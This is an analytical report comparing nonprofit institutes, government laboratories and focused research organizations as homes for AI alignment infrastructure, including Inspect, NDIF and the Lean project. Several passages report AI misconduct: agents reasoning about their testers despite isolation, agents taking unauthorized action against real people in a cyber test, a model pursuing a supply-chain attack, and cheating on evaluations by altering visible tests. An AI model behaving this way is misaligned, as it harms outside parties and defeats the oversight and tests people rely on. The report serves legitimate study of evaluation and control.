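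Security requirements could also prevent Resolution from sharing what it builds. It expects to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking for dual use, and hopes to share its automation software with related organizations. It says it doesn't know how such sharing would fit with the security needed for full access to frontier models. Researchers can publish findings about an unreleased model, but people without access to that model can't use tools that work only with it.

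Joining an AI developer would have given the founders easier access to models and spared them much of the security work. They stayed outside for two main reasons. If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, they want to be able to say so loudly. They also believe that safety research at AI developers has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work there would draw them toward the same ones. They acknowledge that urgent work could also narrow the research at their own organization.

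Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Making a third of the money conditional protects the funder if Resolution can't find enough good people. But headcount is a poor measure of whether the research is working, and an institute that gets more money when it hires more people may hire too fast.

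### What a large institute does to small ones

Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams already limits what funders can support, and that its own recruiting from the same group may make the shortage worse. It also has no current plans to hire people who need substantial mentorship, which could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. At 40 to 80 staff, it would employ roughly three to five times as many people as EleutherAI. If it hired the main maintainer of a small group's tool, the tool's users might lose more than Resolution gained.

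As remedies, the founders want to cooperate with groups that train researchers, and they promise to speak up for smaller organizations with funders. The base grant also includes a small budget for passing money on, partly to the shared infrastructure that Resolution itself uses. Resolution has not said how large this budget is, but even two percent of the base grant would be about $2.2 million, most of what EleutherAI spent in a year. Money can't immediately replace an experienced maintainer, though, so a funder who supports a large institute would do well to ask whom it intends to hire and what those people now maintain.

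### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder so far. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called Coefficient Giving the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It has also supported EleutherAI, and it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

Institutes that share a funder could all lose their money at once. Suppose ten institutes each have a 10 percent chance of losing their main grant in a given year. On average one of them will lose it, however many funders there are. But the chance that all ten lose their grants in the same year is one in ten if they share a funder that might leave the field altogether, compared with one in ten billion if each has its own funder and the funders decide independently. Shared infrastructure is especially vulnerable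 because the group that maintains a tool and the groups that use it may all depend on the same donor. Even when the money is secure, a founder whose idea doesn't appeal to the main funder may have no one else to ask.

Some institutes have found several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that the safety research group had raised that sum from multiple funders. Ai2 has added public and corporate money to its funding from Allen's fortune. But much of Ai2's new money is for science in general, and institutes that work only on alignment have fewer potential donors. Resolution expects more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation, and also after Anthropic's IPO. That would increase the number of funders, although the new ones would owe their wealth to AI developers.

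Relying on one large funder can also be an advantage because it can decide quickly. Coefficient Giving could approve $160 million in six weeks because it didn't have to wait for anyone else. For a test suite that may be out of date in seven months, a quick decision may be worth more than having several funders. A second funder matters much more for a hosted service that has to run for years.

### Engineers and upkeep

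Small institutes also have trouble paying engineers. If EleutherAI's budget is still about what it was in early 2025, it has less than $200,000 a year per staff member, counting part-timers, to cover pay, computing and everything else. The earlier comparison of AI agents and human programmers assumed $250,000 for one engineer. Former EleutherAI employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

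EleutherAI has managed partly because outsiders do much of the work for free. Volunteers and company employees wrote many of the fixes in the May release of its harness, and AI agents should make such contributions easier. But somebody still has to decide which changes to accept. EleutherAI's *Staff* lists seven people on the team responsible for evaluation infrastructure, and the same team handles open data and models, training software and high-performance computing. The harness is therefore vulnerable to the loss of one or two people, however many outsiders contribute.

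A more basic objection is that researchers build their reputations on papers and get little credit for fixing old software. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework, illustrates the risk to users. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that HELM has depended on volunteers since June 1, 2026, with no new features and no new tests on its leaderboards. Existing tests may also break as companies withdraw models or change how users connect to them, according to the policy. The policy does not attribute the change to academic incentives, but a university usually finds it harder than an institute to give someone a permanent job consisting mainly of repairs.

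An institute can create such a job but may not. EleutherAI cites more than 200 papers as evidence of its impact, and an institute that has to impress research funders will find a new paper easier to present than a year of corrected scores. The simplest remedy is for the funder to pay for upkeep separately. A grant could cover a named maintainer's salary for three years and require confirmed scoring errors to be corrected within 30 days. At $250,000 a year, this would cost $750,000, nearly twice the $400,000 spent on building the tool.

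## Placing the work in a government laboratory

A government can pay a maintainer from an annual budget without requiring a new proposal or a paper each year. It can also provide classified computers and advice from intelligence agencies, which most donors can't. But the project then depends on politicians, who can change its budget, its task and what it may publish.

### Three arrangements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers can change its priorities without passing a law. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department.

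The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and at 16 of them an outside contractor employs the scientists and manages the work. At Argonne, for instance, the department owns the supercomputers, while a company set up by the University of Chicago runs the laboratory. The department covers the contractor's costs, pays it a fee, and can choose another contractor when the contract ends. If the contractor changes, most of the staff normally keep their jobs. The staff are not civil servants, so a laboratory has more freedom over pay and hiring than a ministry does.

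A government can also pay a university to build and run a facility. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) often does this through a cooperative agreement, a grant under which the agency stays closely involved in the work.

| | Unit inside a ministry | Contractor-run state laboratory | University-run facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Annual, and open to change each year | Annual, plus payments for outside work | A fixed award, often for four or five years |
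| Legal standing | Part of the state, under ministers or agency heads | State property under a management contract | A university project, bound by the terms of its award |
| Secure computing | Can draw on the state's secure systems | Its own supercomputers, some for classified work | Mostly open academic clusters |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with AI developers | Agreements with developers, often for national security work | Rarely; it works mainly with open models |

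Budgets can differ greatly even between similar bodies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. At the $250,000 per engineer assumed earlier, CAISSI could employ 40 engineers if it spent nothing on computing or anything else.

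A government laboratory can get access to unreleased models and companies' internal systems without a legal power to demand it. UK AISI has published alignment tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and its staff have attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could stop. A state has more to offer developers in return than a small nonprofit does. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the policy head of Scale AI, which builds AI tests, valued the US center for its knowledge of many kinds of risk and its ability to bring people together.

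### Inspect

UK AISI's best-known product is Inspect, an evaluation framework. JJ Allaire, who had previously worked on the statistics program RStudio, led its development. In *Case Study*, he describes the aim as a technical base on which researchers, safety organizations, governments and AI developers could work together. UK AISI also needed such software for its own tests, as Anthropic did when it built Petri.

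The institute released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Allaire says trust was a main reason for making it open, since outsiders can check how a government reaches its results. The license also protects users if the government changes, because nobody can take back a version that is already public.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks, a "solver" controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" grades the result. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models cheat at programming. The dataset could contain 100 faulty programs, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. The solver gives the model a command line on an isolated computer and up to 50 steps per program. The scorer runs a hidden copy of the tests, and a second model reads the transcript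 to check whether the first one altered the visible copy instead of fixing the fault. To compare another model, the researcher changes one setting and reruns the evaluation. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each attempt, so a colleague who doubts a score can read what the model did.

By mid-2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests. These counts are weak evidence of how much the tool matters to its users. Apollo Research, the group that tested Claude 4.6, provides better evidence because it switched to Inspect even though doing so was expensive.

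Apollo had used its own framework for all its tests, with tens of thousands of samples. In late 2024, after a three-month trial, it decided to abandon that framework and build every new test in Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks. Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. A general tool would be more complicated than one built for a single team, and new features would arrive more slowly because someone else would set the priorities. Apollo also disagreed with the decision not to prioritize type safety in Inspect. Type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors before the code runs, had been a priority in Apollo's own framework.

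Apollo switched mainly because it expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure isolated computers for agents and tools for studying model internals. It also wanted to share tests with partners, and had found converting them between frameworks painful. Another reason was the quality of Allaire's team, which often answered complex questions within hours and had many requested features ready the next morning. Apollo concluded that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. Apollo was judging particular people as much as a government institute, and Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which now maintains Inspect.

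METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud. One of its engineers calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR also contributes code that helps Inspect run larger and more complex tests, which benefits UK AISI too.

### The Engineering Playbook

An evaluation framework needs somewhere safe to run and access to the models. UK AISI found that most teams were building this supporting infrastructure from scratch and rarely documenting it. In June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, which describes its own system in five layers and links to the code that is public.

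The "Evaluate" layer is the testing framework. "Isolate" covers the sealed environments in which models run untrusted code, with stronger containment for riskier tests. "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so an organization can see what each researcher sent and control spending. "Run" is the platform where researchers work, including their machines and data. "Scale" is for hosting the largest open models on supercomputers. A lone researcher can use just one of these layers, and a new institute can copy the whole design.

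The institute's experience in 2026 shows why isolation is hard to get right. In April it reported on an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. By late September the institute had disclosed a much worse incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on).

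On October 1, UK AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Anyone who copied its isolation methods in June would benefit from comparing them with the later changes. But the institute published its failure, so other builders of test environments can learn from it. It has continued to release tools, including ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy models under control, and Transect, which helps people read the long records that agents leave. It isn't yet clear whether any of these will become as widely used as Inspect, so a funder shouldn't treat Inspect as the typical product of a government institute.

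### Public facilities run by universities

Inspect mainly tests models from the outside. Researchers who need access to model internals can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. With NDIF, a researcher writes a short program that specifies which of these numbers to record or change. NDIF's software sends the program to a server where the model is already loaded. The server carries out the instructions as it runs the model, then returns the results.

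For example, a researcher may want to know where a model represents the country in the sentence "The capital of France is". The program first runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and records the numbers at layer 30. It then runs the model on the French sentence but replaces the numbers at that layer with the Italian ones. If the model now answers "Rome", the inserted numbers must have carried information about the country. Repeating the experiment at other layers shows where the information appears and where it stops affecting the answer.

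Sharing a model saves hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If 30 groups each loaded a copy, they would occupy 300 processors, many of them idle between experiments. With NDIF's approach, they could share one copy on ten processors, although they would sometimes have to wait. Researchers can also test an experiment on a small model on their own computers and then run the same code on a large one.

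NSF's grant to NDIF is worth about $9 million over four years. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of public awards, shows that NSF had committed $1.6 million of it at the start and $6.2 million by August 2025. The University of Illinois supplies the computing capacity from a cluster, so the service costs more than the grant. NDIF lists three software engineers, which is few for a national service that has to run at all hours.

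NDIF now offers free remote access, but it has been a working service for only a short time. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, written in 2026 when nearly half the grant period had passed, still described what researchers "will be able to" do with it. The agreement ends in April 2028. If NSF doesn't renew it and nobody else takes over, researchers will still have the software but will lose access to the models NDIF keeps loaded.

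NDIF gets some of its computing through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects US researchers with computers, data, models and software from government agencies and companies. NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

In September 2026 NSF confirmed that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead a new operations center for NAIRR, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The award is $35 million over five years, according to San Diego's own announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million* reported the same figure a year earlier as the maximum NSF was offering.

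The award is $7 million a year and pays for a single website for accessing NAIRR's resources, along with user support, training and coordination. NAIRR's public and private partners still provide the processors. At the time of NSF's offer, Congress had not authorized a full-scale version of NAIRR, so whether it lasts depends on a five-year agreement and on its partners continuing to contribute. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by a company that helps people apply for grants, points out that NSF terminated many other awards in the same period.

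NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and security are among its stated goals, but NSF's examples also include identifying farm pests and planning cancer treatment. An alignment group can get computing from NAIRR, as NDIF has done, without building anything, but it has to share that computing with every other field that uses AI.

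### The Alignment Project

A ministry can also pay outsiders to do the work. UK AISI runs The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that started in 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI had raised the total to £27 million, and the fund had chosen its first 60 projects. If all the money went to those projects, they would average £450,000 each.

That is about the size of the first budget for the labeled dataset in the earlier example, but it would not fund the hosted service for half a year. Spreading money this widely suits research better than infrastructure, which benefits more from a few well-funded builders. Coefficient Giving's grant to a single organization, Resolution, was more than four times the size of the whole fund.

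The fund has two advantages over building everything inside the ministry. If ministers lose interest in alignment, a university group with a signed grant can continue its work until the money runs out, whereas a team of civil servants may quickly be reassigned. The fund also gives UK AISI access to people who would never join the civil service. But the ministry still needs someone who understands the research well enough to choose the projects, and members of the institute's alignment team left to found Resolution.

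### What a change of politics did in Britain

The British government renamed its AI *Safety* Institute (UK AISI) the AI *Security* Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Alignment researchers could reasonably have feared that the institute would drop their subject too.

So far this hasn't happened. The Alignment Project began after the renaming, and in 2026 the institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research and studied whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Cyber tests take up a large part of its recent publications, but they have also revealed conduct that alignment researchers care about. In July, for instance, the institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The new name probably helps it defend such work to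 a finance ministry, but probably also makes it harder to justify work on values or long-term goals that has no obvious connection to security.

### What happened to CAISSI

The US center has had a much harder time. In late 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it worked closely with its British counterpart, and the two published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

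The center's official tasks leave little room for alignment. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden malicious behavior in the foreign ones, and opposes foreign regulation it considers burdensome. Anyone building a deception test there would have to present it as a security tool or a better measurement method. Presenting it as a measurement method might work, since the center has published research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

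Its leadership changed three times in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST then took over temporarily, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

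The center was also short of money. In January, White House science director Michael Kratsios told Congress that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, or ten times its present allocation, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

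The most serious change for outside researchers was a reported pause in publication. On June 2 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported from unnamed sources that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to make the center's research as public as possible, because open findings help other researchers and test builders.

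The center has kept publishing general guides and reports on foreign models since the reported order, so the Associated Press story in November went a little too far in saying that it had stopped publishing its research. It has released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. In October it joined the NSA (2026) and other agencies in issuing advice on handling AI incidents. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. But researchers get much less information from the center about American models, which are the ones most of them want to understand.

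In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. An unnamed official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but a funder who wants a test suite that foreign researchers and rival companies will trust should worry more about changed or suppressed findings.

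These events would have done less damage to a product like Inspect. If ministers had ordered its team to stop publishing, users could have kept the last version and repaired it themselves. Nobody outside the center can continue a series of model assessments, because each new one requires the center's access and permission to publish. A founder who works with a government can reduce this risk by getting an open license into the initial agreement and keeping a complete copy of the product outside the government.

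### Secret tests in public hands

An open license doesn't help when the product has to stay secret. In October 2026 the center and Scale AI released the results of their first joint benchmark, DualChem. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them secret. Roughly 30 frontier models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

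The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to write the test. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025, and the first benchmark appeared 20 months later. The test suite in the earlier example would have stayed useful for only about seven months. DualChem can still measure improvement, but a government that needs 20 months per benchmark will struggle to keep up in areas where models improve faster.

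NIST's test and evaluation division, which is separate from CAISSI, is building a more general service. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the division's program, which grades models on data available only to NIST. A measurement agency is a plausible choice for keeping test questions secret because it doesn't sell models and has a long-standing reputation for accuracy to protect. NIST's older technical divisions may also attract less political attention than a center with "super intelligence" in its name, though both answer to the Commerce Department.

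### The Energy Department laboratories

The national laboratories have the strongest combination of secure computing and technical staff, but so far they have done little aimed at alignment. Their main AI effort is the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Argonne's service for running AI models, described earlier, is also meant for science in general. Alignment researchers can benefit from it as they do from NAIRR.

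The laboratories' safety work has mostly concerned weapons and security. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories to tell dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. The government contributed knowledge of which questions are dangerous, and no company or nonprofit could have obtained that knowledge by itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has also had a center for AI security research since 2023. CAISI's official tasks include coordinating with the Energy Department on tests, but the president's June order assigned the new classified cyber measurements to other agencies.

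A national laboratory could probably protect unreleased models better than most alternatives, which would make it a serious candidate to host a service that lets outsiders study them. But many alignment researchers are foreign citizens or have no security clearance, so they couldn't use the service if it ran on classified machines. The laboratory would lose much of its advantage over a university if it used open machines instead.

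## Running the work as a time-limited focused research organization

A focused research organization (FRO) is set up with a planned end, unlike nonprofit institutes and government laboratories, which are open-ended, though donors or politicians sometimes shut them down.

### The 2020 proposal and Convergent Research

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed FROs in a 2020 policy memo. They argued that some research tools take more engineering than a university laboratory can organize but would not make an investor any money. Both had been fellows of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that has promoted the idea since. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023), an FAS article, describes such tools as "neither profitable nor publishable".

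In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that plans FROs, finds money for them and oversees them after launch. It has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. A few FROs have started outside Convergent, such as Bind Research, a British drug-discovery group. But in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), Marblestone and Gamick wrote that they knew of no other organization devoted to creating FROs.

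The model has therefore depended heavily on one parent organization and the people who started it. In November 2026 Convergent Research announced that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on December 1 and become an adviser. Gamick was still its president in April, so some of the experience should remain. A funder about to sign a five-year agreement should still ask who will run the parent organization during those five years.

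### What an FRO costs

For their first launches, Marblestone and Gamick looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. At the midpoint of each range, 20 people work for five years on $35 million, so the cost per person-year is

*$35,000,000 / (20 × 5) = $350,000*.

That would pay for an engineer at the $250,000 assumed earlier and leave $100,000 for computing, equipment and administration. But the ranges allow very different projects. Thirty people working for seven years on $20 million would cost about $95,000 each per year, while ten people spending $50 million in three years would cost almost $1.7 million each per year, presumably because most of the money would go on machines. If Convergent has launched 11 FROs, its $400 million total comes to about $36 million each, close to the midpoint of the budget range, although part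 of the money pays for the parent's work.

The two example products from earlier in the comparison are much too small for an FRO of standard size. The dataset costs $400,000, or little more than one person-year, and three years of the hosted service cost $3.6 million, or about ten person-years. A suitable project would be something more like a family of open models with complete training records.

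British FROs can have smaller budgets. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* suggested £10 million to £14 million over three to five years. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $18 million, less than the low end of the usual range.

### From bottleneck to exit

Convergent begins by asking scientists which missing tool or dataset holds back their whole field. Few have an answer ready, because planning a 20-person project takes time away from experiments and papers, and hardly anyone would fund the plan. So Convergent hires fellows to survey a field, runs workshops and issues open calls that offer funding. It then discards ideas that an existing organization could carry out. Marblestone says in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* that if an existing institution could do the work with more money, it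 probably isn't a job for an FRO.

Many proposals for alignment infrastructure would fail this test. A ministry built Inspect, and EleutherAI built its evaluation harness with a small staff and many volunteers. A project to build a new family of open models might pass, but its founders would have to explain why a grant to Ai2 wouldn't be enough. That case has become easier to make since the core of Ai2's Olmo team left.

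Marblestone and Gamick think science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps suitable for FROs. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) gives an earlier figure of about 100, which came from multiplying 20 fields by a few bottlenecks each. Both figures are little more than informed guesses.

To turn their ideas into organizations, founders in Britain spent six months in a residency, working 20 hours a week, and received £20,000 each. They interviewed future users, held a workshop with others in their field, and wrote a technical plan and budget to present to funders. Most FROs then become independent nonprofits or subsidiaries of nonprofits, though Convergent Research also allowed companies.

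An FRO makes its most important decisions at go/no-go points, where the team tests whether its central idea works and stops if it doesn't. Suppose an FRO wants to train a family of open models that lets researchers see how deception develops. After nine months, the team could train a deceptive habit into one small model and ask two outside groups to find the stage of training that caused it. If neither group can, training larger models the same way would probably waste money.

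Stopping unsuccessful FROs early can save a funder a lot of money. Suppose ten FROs each cost $7 million a year, and six have a central idea that turns out to be wrong. Running all ten for five years costs $350 million. Stopping those six after one year reduces the total to $182 million, with $70 million spent on all ten in the first year and $112 million on the other four over the next four years.

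Somebody has to be willing to stop a failing project, and the team may be reluctant because its members would lose their jobs. Convergent sits on FRO boards, deals with funders, provides shared services such as human resources, and may help to change a strategy or replace executives. This makes it better placed than a distant donor to notice that a project is failing. But Convergent has its own reputation to protect, so an important go/no-go test should have at least one outside judge.

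The team also plans from the start who will take over the product. Convergent lists three possible homes for it, which are a lasting foundation (".org"), a state-supported body (".gov") or a company (".com"). For the family of models, a nonprofit institute could keep the files and documentation, a public computing center could host the models for researchers, or a company could sell access to them. Each FRO has an "impact committee" of experts who help it find users and a route to wider adoption.

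There is little evidence so far on how well these exits work. In December 2025 Marblestone told FAS that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spinouts would come soon. Most of Convergent's FROs are too young to have reached a five-year end date.

### What the founders got wrong

Many early FRO proposals modeled their milestones on those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder that writes specific numerical targets into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams couldn't predict the right targets years in advance and learned most from failures. They now advise a fixed overall aim, intermediate goals that can change, and short-term plans that the team revises several times a year.

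Startup measures didn't work either. A startup can report revenue, new users or another round of investment, but a team building a scientific instrument may have none of these for years and still be doing well.

When milestones are flexible, the funder may not be able to tell a sensible change of plan from a lack of direction. The founders' experience suggests committing to only a few measurable milestones in advance. A grant could fix the purpose, the first go/no-go test and its date, and leave the team free to decide how to proceed.

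Raising more money halfway through was another problem. Suppose a five-year FRO starts with enough money for three years and needs a year to raise the rest. It has to start fundraising by the end of its second year, perhaps before it has released anything, and its leaders will spend much of the third year talking to donors. Convergent now tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several funders, and presses teams on how little they need.

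Convergent would also like to start some projects with just enough money to test their hardest problems, which is difficult to combine with full funding at the start. A funder could do both by making a conditional pledge of $35 million, paying $7 million for the first year, and releasing the rest automatically if the project passed its go/no-go test. The team would then have no reason to look for other donors unless the project failed the test.

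Founders who had trained as scientists also struggled to make large decisions quickly, release imperfect work and manage a growing staff. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Rodriques adds that some founders treat secure funding as permission to ignore everyone outside the team. He advises publishing early and talking regularly to funders even when the FRO doesn't need money, because both bring criticism.

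### Results, and who reported them

Marblestone told FAS that FROs had achieved a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. Marblestone and Gamick report that the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, one of Convergent's FROs, described ways to process nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel.

The two statements may refer to the same work, but they measure different things. Suppose machine time costs $270 per run and preparing each sample costs $10. A sample run alone costs $280. Running 27 samples together cuts the machine cost per sample by a factor of 27, to $10, but the total cost per sample falls only by a factor of 14, to $20. A funder who hears that a tool is 27 times better should ask which costs the figure includes.

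E11 Bio works on mapping the connections between brain cells. Tracing a cell's thin branches through millions of images is slow because software often confuses neighboring cells, and people have to correct the mistakes. E11 gives cells molecular labels that help the software tell them apart. It aims to make such maps a hundred times cheaper. In December 2025, Marblestone claimed more modestly that the new methods "could help" make it affordable to map an entire mammalian brain.

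Other FROs have released datasets, which are closer to what alignment researchers need. One maps how drugs interact with their targets in the body, and Marblestone calls it the largest of its kind. Another is a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people added alkaline material to it. Anyone can confirm that such datasets exist, but their value depends on how other scientists use them.

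All these claims come from people with a stake in the model. Marblestone and Gamick raise money for FROs, and FAS has campaigned for them. Marblestone says outside scientists reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, but a favorable review of a plan is weak evidence that the finished product was worth $35 million. One would expect at least a few of almost a dozen high-risk launches to have failed a go/no-go test, but the founders don't mention any that did in their account of their lessons. Rodriques himself describes FROs as still an experiment, "or really many experiments".

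### Lean

The Lean FRO, which develops software that is free to use, is the closest comparison for a team building tools for alignment research. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first defines an even number as 2*k* for some whole number *k*, then takes two such numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, and shows that their sum is 2(*k* + *m*). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and previously checked theorems. Readers don't have to check the steps themselves, but they still have to make sure that the theorem says what its author intended.

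Lean is older than the FRO model. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers later built mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics, on top of it. Convergent identified Lean in its early surveys as a way for mathematicians to trust each other's proofs, and the Lean FRO started in 2023. Its team has worked on the language, package management tools, documentation, and automation that fills in routine proof steps.

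Checking proofs by computer turned out to be very useful for training AI. A model can propose thousands of proofs, Lean can reject the faulty ones, and the developer can reward the model for the rest without paying a mathematician to grade them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Startups such as Harmonic also build AI systems that write proofs in Lean.

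Convergent Research credits its FROs with "enabling" AlphaProof. Marblestone told FAS that software from FROs was the basis for a new AI-for-mathematics industry and was helping to produce companies worth more than $1 billion.

These companies have clearly gained a lot from Lean, but it is harder to say how much they gained from the FRO. Lean and mathlib existed before the FRO, and DeepMind announced AlphaProof only about a year after it started. Without the FRO, volunteers would have continued some of the work, and companies that depended on Lean would have had a reason to pay for more of it, though those companies might also have made separate, incompatible versions. The FRO's contribution is the difference between Lean as it is now and as it would otherwise have been, which is probably substantial but is much less than the value of the whole industry.

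Lean still shows that an FRO can take over software that people already use and do the work that volunteers and academics tend to neglect. This may be more promising for alignment research than building new software. A funder could look for a tool with many users and too few engineers, such as EleutherAI's evaluation harness, and pay a small team to work on it for several years.

Lean is also dual-use. Resolution could use it to check its planned proofs about training methods, and Marblestone and Gamick expect AI-assisted proofs about software to improve security. But Lean also helps AI developers train more capable models, so anyone who funds an open proof checker for safety is funding that use too.

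### FROs for AI safety

None of the seven FROs that Convergent Research named in 2025 works mainly on AI safety. Apart from Lean, they work on biology, brain technology and carbon in the ocean. That year, Marblestone and Gamick wrote that Convergent was looking into FROs for controlling AI systems.

Britain came closest to launching a focused research organization (FRO) for alignment research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research, backed Convergent Research's 2025 residency for FRO founders. Applicants had to address one of ARIA's chosen fields, which included mathematics for safe AI. Nearly 100 teams applied, and Convergent accepted five. *UK FRO Residency Symposium*, Convergent's invitation to their final presentations, lists "Hardware for trustworthy AI" as one of the topics. Marblestone and Gamick describe the concept as hardware-enabled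 governance, which generally means building controls into AI chips or giving inspectors a way to verify how a company has used them.

Shah (2026) reported in *One year of Activation Partners* that ARIA chose two of the five for its main funding. Neither was the hardware project. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £14 million for Meridial, which is building a microscope to track connections in living brains, and £7 million for Echo Labs, which wants to forecast the condition of ecosystems. At $350,000 per person-year and $1.30 to the pound, Echo Labs' award would pay for about 26 person-years, or a team of six or seven for four years.

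This is weak evidence against AI safety FROs. The call was for only one or two launches, so even if all five teams had been equally good, each would have had at least a 60 percent chance of not being selected. The hardware team could also look for another funder.

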